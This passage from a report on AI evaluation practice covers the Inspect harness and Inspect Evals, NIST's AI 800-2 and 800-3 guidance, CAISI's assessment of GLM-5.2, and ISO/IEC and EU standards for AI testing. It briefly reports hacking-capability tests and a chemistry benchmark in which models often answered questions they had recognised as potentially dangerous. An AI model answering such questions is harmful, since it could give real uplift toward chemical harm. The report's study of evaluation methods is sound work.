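The mistake matters more for some conclusions than for others. With 12 successes in 12 runs, one can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is above about 78%, but only on the network as AISI had set it up. The result is much weaker evidence about a model that starts outside the network. It is still good evidence that the Astra models are better at this than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on the same network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

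### Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a collection of published benchmarks that volunteers and staff have rewritten for Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created it with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research organization. AISI said in its launch post that organizations were keeping separate implementations of the same benchmarks, which led to duplicated work and little peer review. The collection had more than 70 evaluations in mid-2025 and now has more than 200, including GPQA, SWE-bench and several tests of hacking ability.

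Rewriting a benchmark can easily change it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers tried to prevent this during the project's first eight months. Volunteers worked in five-week groups, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering the benchmark's method, its scoring and how to verify the new version, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed it. Volunteers then checked each other's code in pairs. Automated tests covered the basic functions, and people read the logs to check that a strong model or a human could complete the tasks.

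The last step was to run a frontier model on part of the benchmark and compare its score with the published one. If the two differed by more than 5%, someone had to investigate. Abbas and colleagues say such differences were fairly common, because benchmark papers tend to leave out details such as the temperature or the API version.

Volunteers were supposed to run the whole benchmark if they could afford to, but often they couldn't and used a random subset instead, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. The 5% rule is not very reliable on such small subsets. Suppose the published score is 70%, the subset has 100 questions, and 5% means five percentage points. The standard error is then about 4.6 points, so a perfect reimplementation would fail the check roughly a quarter of the time. A reimplementation whose true score was 5 points too low would pass about half the time, and one whose true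 score was 10 points too low would pass about one time in six.

The maintainers could do much better by comparing the two versions question by question. Abbas and colleagues recommend this method for comparing two models, and it works just as well for two implementations of one benchmark. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two scores on question $i$, the standard error of the average difference over $N$ questions is

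$$\frac{SD(d)}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Suppose the two versions disagree on 6 of the 100 questions, three in each direction. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 2.4 points. An evaluator who had only the two average scores and treated them as independent would get a standard error of about 6.5 points. Calculating the smaller error requires the original answers for each question, and many benchmark papers publish only averages.

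Maintainers also have to decide what to do when the original benchmark is wrong. Inspect Evals includes CyberMetric, the benchmark with the misleading placeholder in its prompt. Keeping the original prompt reproduces a known fault, but fixing it means nobody can compare the new scores with the older ones. Maintainers who check their version against published scores have a reason to keep the fault. I expect most users would want the corrected version, but a regulator comparing a new model with an older one may need both, under different version numbers.

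The maintainers also have to repeat the manual checks whenever an implementation changes, so a benchmark that matched the original in 2025 may not match it now. Since the UK AI Security Institute released *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) in November, only pre-approved contributors can submit code to the collection. Everyone else can add a register listing that points to their own implementation. A listing alone is therefore not evidence that anyone has compared the implementation with the original.

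Funding is another weak point for software that government testers may depend on. AISI paid for early development and maintenance. A later proposal, Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, asked for only $50,000 to keep the project running while it looked for a wider range of funders.

### Who uses Inspect and the alternatives

Inspect has spread well beyond the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* counts more than 240 contributors. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR runs its evaluations on a platform it built on Inspect. AISI also mentions other government institutions but doesn't name them. Arcadia Impact's proposal names CAISI and RAND as users of Inspect Evals, but it is a funding request and so not the most neutral source.

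The main alternatives do somewhat different jobs:

| Software | Made by | Best suited to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI and Meridian Labs | agents and question-answering | active, with frequent releases in 2026 |
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | benchmarks on open models | still releasing new versions in 2025 |
| HELM | Stanford University | comparing many models on the same tests | still releasing new versions in 2025 |
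| Task Standard and Vivaria | METR | long agent tasks | METR has moved to Inspect |

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness is popular with people who train models because it can run many standard benchmarks on a model's weights and read the probabilities the model assigns to answers. Some of its tests need those probabilities, so they don't work on closed models.

HELM is closer to a public survey of models. Stanford's researchers run many models on the same tests with the same prompts, and they measure qualities such as robustness and bias as well as accuracy. They also publish the individual prompts and answers, which allowed *Every Eval Ever* to find the problems in HELM's records.

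METR's Task Standard is a format for describing a task, including how to set up its container, what instructions to give and how to score the result. It leaves the choice of agent to the evaluator. METR built a separate platform, Vivaria, to run agents on those tasks. The Task Standard was good for portability because an organization could share a task without sharing its whole system. But that portability depends on software that supports the format, and METR's move to Inspect gives others less reason to maintain Vivaria.

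### Should everyone use the same harness?

The best argument for a common harness is that it removes unintended differences between evaluations. No regulator would want to have to explain, during a dispute with a developer, why different harnesses gave different scores for the same model, as happened with LLaMA 65B on MMLU.

A common harness also saves a lot of work. Apollo Research said that some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. Agent benchmarks used to be slow and complicated to set up, and AISI's launch post for Inspect Evals says that many now run with a single command. This matters most for a regulator with a small technical staff. Such a regulator would still need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to manage calls to model providers, and enough computing power. AISI published its playbook partly because most teams were building all of this from scratch.

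However, evaluators who share a harness also share its bugs. Suppose five evaluators test a model, each with a random error of about 2 points, on a harness with a bug that lowers the model's score by 5 points. Their results will be close together, and the average will have a standard error of only 0.9 points, but it will be about 5 points too low. The agreement may make an official more confident in the wrong score.

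Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk for Inspect Evals. Popular software probably makes it easier to catch bugs that crash a run or produce absurd scores, because more people are looking for them, and a fix reaches everyone at once. A parser bug that takes 4 points off one family of models is harder to notice, because the result looks like a slightly weaker model. If Meta had tested LLaMA 65B with the leaderboard's harness, there would have been no discrepancy to notice.

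A shared harness can also favor some models. For consistency, Abbas and colleagues ran models without special prompting or scaffolding, but they note that even this may help some models more than others. Zhu and colleagues' study is a more extreme case, because its shared scaffold seems to have suited GPT-4o badly.

This objection applies mostly to the scaffold, and evaluators can share a harness without sharing a scaffold. Inspect can run outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI on its own tasks, with the same sandbox and scorer. A regulator could ask for one result with Inspect's standard agent, to help it compare models, and another with whatever scaffold the developer thinks is best, to learn more about what the model can do. Running both roughly doubles the cost, and the evaluator also has to record the outside agent's version.

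The remedy for shared bugs is to keep at least one independent implementation and use it when a result matters, for instance when a score falls close to a legal or safety threshold. The second run does not have to cover the whole benchmark. If two harnesses disagree on 6% of 200 questions, about equally in both directions, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, which is small enough to detect most harness errors of 5 points or more.

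## NIST guidance on testing and evaluating AI

Evaluators who share a harness still have to decide which test to run, how often to run it and what they can conclude from the score. In the United States, the main official advice on these decisions comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. NIST began testing automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, and by the count in NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* it has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

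### What NIST and CAISI do

CAISI, the part of NIST that works with the developers of the most capable models, began as the AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Most of its guidance so far appeared under the name CAISI. Its mission, as stated in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

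NIST can't fine a company for ignoring its advice on AI, which becomes binding only if someone with the authority to require it adopts it. A legislature can refer to a NIST document in a law, and an agency can write one into its contracts, as the Pentagon did with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information on contractors' computers. A court could also treat NIST guidance as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the center into law. That would give the center a firmer legal basis but wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to follow its guidance.

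NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides an organization's work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under "Measure", the organization chooses metrics for the risks it has identified, tests the system and documents the tests. This is so general that two companies could both follow it and run completely different tests. To fill in the details, NIST released a draft in August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, with a four-stage method for building a customized assessment (TEVV is testing, evaluation, verification and validation). A hospital could use this method to test what matters to it, but its results would not necessarily be comparable with anyone else's.

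### Benchmark evaluations step by step

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the guidance most relevant to comparing models. CAISI released it as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for the technical staff of organizations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. It covers both language models and agents, in three parts and a glossary.

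The evaluator first defines the objective and chooses benchmarks to fit it. For example, an agency buying a help-desk chatbot wants to know how well it will handle ordinary requests with the product's usual settings, while an agency worried about cyberattacks wants to know the most that a determined user could get the model to do.

Next the evaluator implements the benchmark and runs it. For agents, this includes setting a budget and deciding whether the agent may use the internet, a point ExecutiveGov highlighted in its summary of the draft. An agent with internet access could look up the answers to a public benchmark.

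The last part covers analysis and reporting. CAISI recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores and qualify their claims. For example, an evaluator could report that an agent fixed 75% of the problems in a coding benchmark with a budget of 500,000 tokens, but not that it could do three-quarters of a programmer's job.

AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. It leaves out tests in which experts attack a model's safeguards by hand, and studies of how people perform with and without a model's help. CAISI acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective and recommends them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money. It promised guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, and on November 24, 2026, it released a draft on one of them, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due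 by February 22. "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know.

AI 800-2's coverage of agents has made it useful outside the United States. NAAIMES, the international network of government testers, left agent evaluations out of its own guidance and referred readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for scaffold design, sandboxes and reliability.

### Two meanings of accuracy

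On February 19, 2026, NIST announced AI 800-3, a companion publication on statistics, in *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The main point of AI 800-3 is that evaluators use "accuracy" for two different quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the uncertainty is different.

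Suppose a benchmark has $n$ questions, the model has probability $q_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly, and the evaluator asks every question $K$ times. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q_i(1-q_i)}{K}}.$$

It shrinks toward zero as the number of runs grows. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator also has to allow for the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark:

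$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q)+\frac{\overline{q(1-q)}}{K}\right)}.$$

The first term in the brackets is the variance of the $q_i$ between questions, which does not depend on $K$.

For example, imagine a model that always gets 130 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions right, always gets 24 wrong and has an even chance on the other 44. Its expected score is 76.8%, with these standard errors in percentage points:

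| | 1 run | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.0 | 2.5 |

With one run, the usual formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ gives 3.0, which is right for generalized accuracy but much too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST found the same pattern in real data. It also found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

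A regulator could need either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy would be enough to apply a rule that any model scoring above 80% on a named test needs extra safeguards. A rule about a model's knowledge of chemistry would require generalized accuracy. An estimate of generalized accuracy is harder to justify than the formula suggests, because benchmark questions are rarely a random sample of any larger set of questions. GPQA-Diamond, for example, includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

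NIST also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a standard method in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, question $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$ drawn from a normal distribution, and the probability $p_{ij}$ of a correct answer satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i-\delta_j.$$

NIST tried this approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, so an evaluator has to check that those assumptions fit the data.

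The method also reveals differences that an average hides. Some of the models averaged about 83% on two tasks in a reasoning benchmark, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, they tended to give consistent results on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, their results on any one question were less consistent. This inconsistency is a bigger concern for a user who can ask only once, because the user can't prevent the errors by avoiding certain questions.

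### Checking CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good test of how much an outsider can learn from a report by the center that wrote the guidance. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CAISI concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking.

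| | What CAISI published | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | to assess GLM-5.2 and compare it with leading US and Chinese models | the decision that the results should inform |
| Benchmarks | a description of each | the tasks in the private ones |
| Model | where it got the weights, their numerical precision, the types of chip | a checksum for the weights, the inference engine and its version |
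| Settings | a statement that it used the developer's recommendations | the values themselves |
| Agent | Inspect's ReAct agent, with token or message limits | the version of Inspect, the exact changes for ExploitBench |
| Scoring | the metric for each benchmark | the model that graded science answers, the number of attempts per task |
| Uncertainty | standard errors | which kind of accuracy they describe, results for each question |

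This is more than most developers publish. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers so that no outside host could affect the results, and it reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks to check for errors in its setup. On one of them, GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%. A short question-and-answer test like this is a reasonable check of the basic configuration, but it could easily miss a fault that appears only in long agent runs.

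CAISI also defined its token budgets precisely. It counted

$$\text{output}+0.23\times\text{unique input}+0.02\times\text{total input}.$$

An agent resends its growing transcript to the model at every step, so its total input can be very large. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens, reads 800,000 unique tokens and sends 15 million tokens in total. Its weighted total is 784,000, which is within the budget of 1 million for some of CAISI's tests but over the 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. If an evaluator capped only the output at 500,000, the same agent could finish. CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets.

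For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and printed it in full. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI doesn't say whether the competing models got Z.ai's prompt, their own developers' prompts or a standard one.

Readers can work out some missing details from the standard errors. Under the formula for generalized accuracy, the GPQA-Diamond errors are consistent with one attempt at each of 198 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, the errors for four of the five models are consistent with the full set of 489 problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro's error of 2.8 points is consistent with about 250 problems, so CAISI probably tested that model on only about half of the set.

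The errors for ExploitBench are more worrying. This test has 41 software vulnerabilities, with 16 flags that mark how far the model gets in exploiting each one, or 656 flags in all. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. That is what one gets by assuming three attempts and treating all 1,968 results as independent:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.214\times0.786}{1968}}\approx0.009.$$

The same calculation reproduces the errors for the other three models with ExploitBench scores. If CAISI calculated them this way, the errors are probably too small, because a model's results on the flags for one vulnerability tend to be correlated. For example, a model that can't even crash a program is unlikely to take control of it.

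Later in July, the joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The 2.6-point gap from the earlier score is about twice the standard error of the difference, if both runs had errors of the size CAISI published. If the true errors are larger, chance could easily explain the gap. A change in the scaffold or budget could also explain it, and nobody could tell which of these was the cause without the records of both runs.

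The claim that GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2 comes from a statistical model much like the one in AI 800-3. CAISI gives each AI model one ability score and each task one difficulty score, and scales the ability scores so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance. CAISI fitted the overall scale to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks, but its table of scores covers only five models and nine benchmarks. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 is among the five, so an outsider would need the rest of the data to check the comparison.

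Outsiders would have the most trouble checking CAISI's disagreement with the developer. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 had scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated software test. This is apparently PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap of 19 points. The gap was 12 points on the public SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the test private makes CAISI's finding more believable, because Z.ai can't have trained on the tasks, but it also prevents Z.ai from checking the finding.

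Even with access to every task, an outsider could repeat only part of the comparison. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but CAISI's capability tests used versions of the leading American models with some safeguards switched off, and the public can't get those versions. The UK AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2, but it used its own hacking tasks and simulated networks, so its results can't confirm CAISI's figures.

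### Comments on the draft

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so the public has mostly had to rely on those that commenters posted themselves. That makes it hard to know how representative the posted comments are, or to trace a later change in the guidance to a particular objection.

In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study AI agents proposed making reliability a separate evaluation objective. An agent that scores 80% may always succeed on 80% of its tasks and always fail on the rest, or it may succeed 80% of the time on every task. The first agent is much easier to use safely because people can learn which tasks not to give it. The statistical methods in AI 800-3 can distinguish these cases if the evaluator runs each task several times.

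The Box Commons, a small organization, raised the issue closest to enforcement in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). It pointed out that evaluation results are increasingly used in certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asked for guidance that covers evaluations done for certification and readers without technical training. AI 800-2 is written mainly for evaluators, but an insurer or a judge needs to tell from a finished report whether the evaluator did the work properly.

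A coalition of civil rights and civil society groups broadly supported the guidance in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and hoped to see it expanded.

### Zero drafts

NIST also tries to influence formal standards, which private organizations and international bodies write by consensus, often over several years. To speed up this process, it prepares "zero drafts", which are preliminary texts with no official status as standards. NIST collects comments on an outline, writes the draft and offers it to a standards body, which can change or ignore it.

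One of these covers AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In its outline, NIST planned a framework for turning an organization's objectives into requirements and then choosing methods to check them. NIST also distinguished properties that no test can establish, even in principle, from those that are merely impractical to test. This distinction would be useful in a standard because it would give evaluators a recognized way to report that a requirement can't be tested, instead of substituting a benchmark that measures something else.

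Hugging Face (2025) liked the flexible approach but objected that NIST had framed evaluation entirely in terms of testing, verification and validation. It asked for worked examples, results that both people and machines can read, and methods for detecting when a model has seen the test questions in training. Flexibility probably makes it easier for a standards body to agree on a standard. It also lets individual evaluators make more of the choices that cause scores to differ, so a regulator would still need a detailed procedure for each test. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have their own procedures for AI testing.

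### New tests and fewer published results

NIST has also started to offer tests that developers can't see in advance. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes its AI Technology Evaluation program, announced in July, which scores models on data that only NIST provides. The program will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it built with the center. It contains 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop reports that Scale keeps the data private and has tested about 30 models. The best got about 67% right. Models often answered even when they had recognized that a question could be dangerous.

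The center stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped. The center has no permanent leader and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence.

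CAISI published the settings and standard errors for its GLM-5.2 report, so outside experts can look for mistakes in it. When an evaluation is unpublished, nobody outside government can do this, even if CAISI followed its own guidance closely. Foreign regulators have another reason to want the details, because CAISI's mission includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by their governments.

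## ISO/IEC standards for AI testing

Regulators who don't want to depend on one country's agency can look to international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. The committee is producing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. Parts 2, 3, 7 and 8, the most relevant here, are all technical specifications, which are more provisional than full International Standards.

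### How ISO and IEC produce a document

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their joint rulebook, the Directives. A national body or another eligible organization proposes a project, and the committee's participating members vote on it. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes. In a large committee, at least five of the members in favor must also nominate experts to do the work. These experts form a working group and write a draft. After that, the two kinds of document follow different routes:

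| Stage | International Standard | Technical specification |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | vote, usually 12 weeks | the same |
| Working draft | experts write until they agree | the same |
| Committee draft | at least 8 weeks for comments (the chair can skip this) | optional |
| Enquiry draft | 12-week vote | none |
| Final draft | 6-week vote | 8-week vote |

An International Standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A technical specification needs only the two-thirds majority. Before the enquiry vote on an International Standard, the committee's chair must also judge whether there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest, and it gives opponents a right to be heard but not a veto.

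The periods in the table add up to 38 weeks for an International Standard and 20 weeks for a technical specification, so writing and negotiation take up most of a project's time. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend trying out a test method together does not count toward the limit.

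ISO publishes a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when members can't yet agree on an International Standard. A technical specification can still contain requirements, so a law or contract could refer to one. But the ISO/IEC Directives allow competing technical specifications with different solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. Two laboratories could therefore both follow an ISO technical specification and still use different methods.

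### Parts 2, 3 and 7

ISO and IEC have finished only Part 2 of these four parts. It explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a general series on software testing, to AI. National bodies could vote on the final draft from June 9 to August 4, 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and ISO and IEC published Part 2 in early November.

The opening pages of *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025*, available from iTeh Standards (2025), describe a risk-based approach in which an organization identifies what could go wrong with its system and chooses tests to match. For example, a bank might worry that its credit-scoring model will get worse as its customers change, which Part 2 calls concept drift. The bank would then test for this, using the 29119 series to plan the tests and document the results.

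Part 2 defines expert systems and classification models but not benchmarks, generative AI or large language models. Someone evaluating a frontier model could use it to organize and document the work. It would probably not help them decide how to extract an answer from a reply or how many tokens to allow an agent, and those choices can change a score by many points.

Part 3 covers verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. It describes formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system's behavior), simulation and evaluation. According to the project's rationale, posted by the British standards body BSI, conventional methods have trouble checking AI systems because the systems use so many features and so much data.

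Work on Part 3 began on November 10, 2022 (DIN's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*), three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A final draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* (2025)), and a second final draft reached the approval stage on February 6, 2026 (ISS's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2*). The American standards body was still selling it as a draft in August (ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026)).

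Part 7 is about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, it covers the process from choosing objectives to reporting the findings and applies to every type of AI system. The committee registered the project on April 15, 2025, so it has until April 2028 to reach the final-draft stage.

### Part 8 and generative AI

Part 8 comes closest to the tests a regulator of general-purpose models would need. It covers "prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI".

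Enterprise Singapore's press release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced on April 20 that Singapore had "put forward a new international standard" for testing generative AI. SC 42 was meeting in Singapore that week, with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), in the trade publication IDM, called the document a proposed international standard and added that such documents usually take several years.

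ISO lists Part 8 as "ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8", where AWI stands for "approved work item" and TS for "technical specification". In June 2026, it was at stage 20.00, meaning the committee had registered the project. A working group had prepared a draft, but the members had not voted on it. Part 2 had already listed the project in November 2025, before the April announcement.

The difference between a specification and a standard affects what an evaluator can truthfully claim. A company that says it tests its chatbot "to the new ISO standard" is at best following an unfinished draft, and nobody can certify compliance with requirements that may still change.

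BSI, the British standards body, posted the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. According to the proposal, evaluators assess these systems with little consistency. The proposal aims to make assessments reproducible and their results easier to compare. Part 8 would cover red teaming and its relation to benchmarking, along with ways to analyze, interpret and document the results. The red teaming would include only attacks through prompts, not data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, or model inversion, in which an attacker tries to recover training data from the model.

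The proposal cites Inspect and the joint tests by government institutes as existing practice. However, it promises a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" without quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. This makes it much harder to compare results. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of harmful prompts. A laboratory that tries 50 of these prompts has a chance of

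$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$$

of seeing no dangerous answers at all. A laboratory that tries 1,000 should see about 20. Both could follow Part 8, and one might report a clean result.

The committee could reduce this problem without choosing a minimum number. It could require evaluators to report the highest failure rate that is consistent with their result. If a laboratory sees no failures in $n$ prompts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 5.8% for 50 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000. (This assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the ones that matter, which is rarely true of red teaming.)

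### Does Part 8 cover agents?

The proposal gives chatbots, summarization, recommender systems and code generation as examples, but does not mention agents or tools. An agent is arguably still a text-to-text system, because the model inside it reads and writes text, including its commands.

But the important results of an agent test are usually outside the text. The scorer in τ-bench checks an airline's database, and AISI's Zero Energy test measured whether a model could break into a network. The evaluator also has to choose a scaffold, a sandbox and a step limit, none of which the proposal discusses. Part 8 will therefore probably leave out agents that use tools, which would exclude most serious tests of hacking and autonomous software work. Tests with images or sound are also outside its scope.

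The working group could ask to widen the scope, which would require a two-thirds vote of the committee. Part 7 should cover red teaming of agents, but only in general terms because it has to suit every kind of AI system. For now, NIST's draft AI 800-2 is more useful for running an agent benchmark.

### European harmonized standards

Following an ISO document is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the European Union, a harmonized standard can have a further legal effect. The European Commission first requests the standard from the European standards bodies, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC. They write and adopt it, and the Commission checks whether it matches the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

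Anyone who complies with the standard then gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. For example, if a company that sells software for screening job applicants follows a harmonized standard on accuracy, an authority that thinks the software is too inaccurate would have to show that it violates the AI Act. Without the standard, the company would have to explain how it had met the Act's accuracy requirement.

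The Act also allows for harmonized standards on general-purpose models. Under Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption of conformity can extend to the duties of these models' developers, including the duty to evaluate the riskiest models, as far as a standard covers those duties.

So far, though, no harmonized standard covers evaluations of general-purpose models. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, such as the screening software. It includes standards on accuracy and robustness, but these are not meant for testing whether a general-purpose model can help with a cyberattack. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models to see how the Code of Practice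 worked. Developers can use the Code to show compliance, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO standard as a European one, and the Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law. ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how to manage AI within an organization, does not fit the AI Act because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, which CEN and CENELEC adopted in July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). The 42119 series could also fit the Act poorly, because the Act is only one of many laws that the series' users have to follow.

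A vague harmonized standard could also leave a regulator worse off than having none. If the Commission cited a standard for general-purpose models as loose as the proposal for Part 8, a developer that had tried only 50 harmful prompts could claim the presumption of conformity. The AI Office would then have to prove that 50 were too few.

### Do consensus standards age too quickly?

Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards for AI evaluation could do more harm than good. Models gain new abilities, sometimes abruptly, and benchmarks become less reliable as their questions leak into training data. A standard that prescribes today's methods could force evaluators to keep using those methods after they stop working and discourage evaluators from trying better ones.

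The history of Part 3 supports this objection, since the project began before ChatGPT was released and was still a draft in August 2026. Once ISO and IEC publish a document, the first edition can go up to five years before the committee has to review it, and each later confirmation can last up to 12 years. Inspect, by contrast, had many new releases in 2026 alone.

The Directives offer some faster routes. A committee can start a revision at any time, but the new text has to go through drafting and voting again. A committee can also answer an urgent question about a document within about four weeks, but the answer cannot change any requirement. Corrections can only fix mistakes, not update outdated information. The most promising option is a maintenance agency, a group that maintains a document needing frequent changes. A committee can also develop and maintain a standard as a database. Either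 could suit a list of benchmarks or known attacks, but the proposal for Part 8 mentions neither.

The objection is also much stronger for some kinds of content than for others. A rule that evaluators must record the model version, the prompt and the number of attempts would have helped with LLaMA 65B in 2023 and would still help now, but a 2023 list of approved benchmarks would be nearly useless now. The plan for Part 8 avoids much of the aging problem by leaving out technical numbers, but this makes results harder to compare.

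### A standing taskforce

Paskov and colleagues propose a permanent EU taskforce to write and update standards for evaluating general-purpose models. Its members would be vetted, independent experts. They would publish new standards regularly, for instance every 12 months, or sooner if a qualified alert showed that something had changed.

The taskforce would also:

- keep the evaluation standards consistent with an up-to-date list of the risks that models pose;
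- describe experiments that would show whether a risk is present;
- identify evaluations for which a standard would not improve safety;
- approve outside evaluators and review them periodically;
- audit evaluations by developers, the AI Office and outside evaluators.

Paskov and colleagues want developers to provide their models' responses on benchmarks, the methods they used to elicit abilities, and the time their staff spent on each evaluation. They also want access to versions of the models without safeguards and the ability to fine-tune them. ISO's working groups have no power to demand such information from a company.

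The paper suggests that the taskforce could be part of either the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum, both of which the AI Act provides for. The Panel's members must be independent of industry, while the Forum can include industry experts and has CEN as a permanent member. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Forum held its second meeting on November 16 and elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial. Leaders of the Panel attended to discuss how the two bodies could work together. Uuk does not mention a taskforce on evaluation standards, although the Forum did discuss AI agents as a possible topic for its advice.

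### Speed, legitimacy and capture

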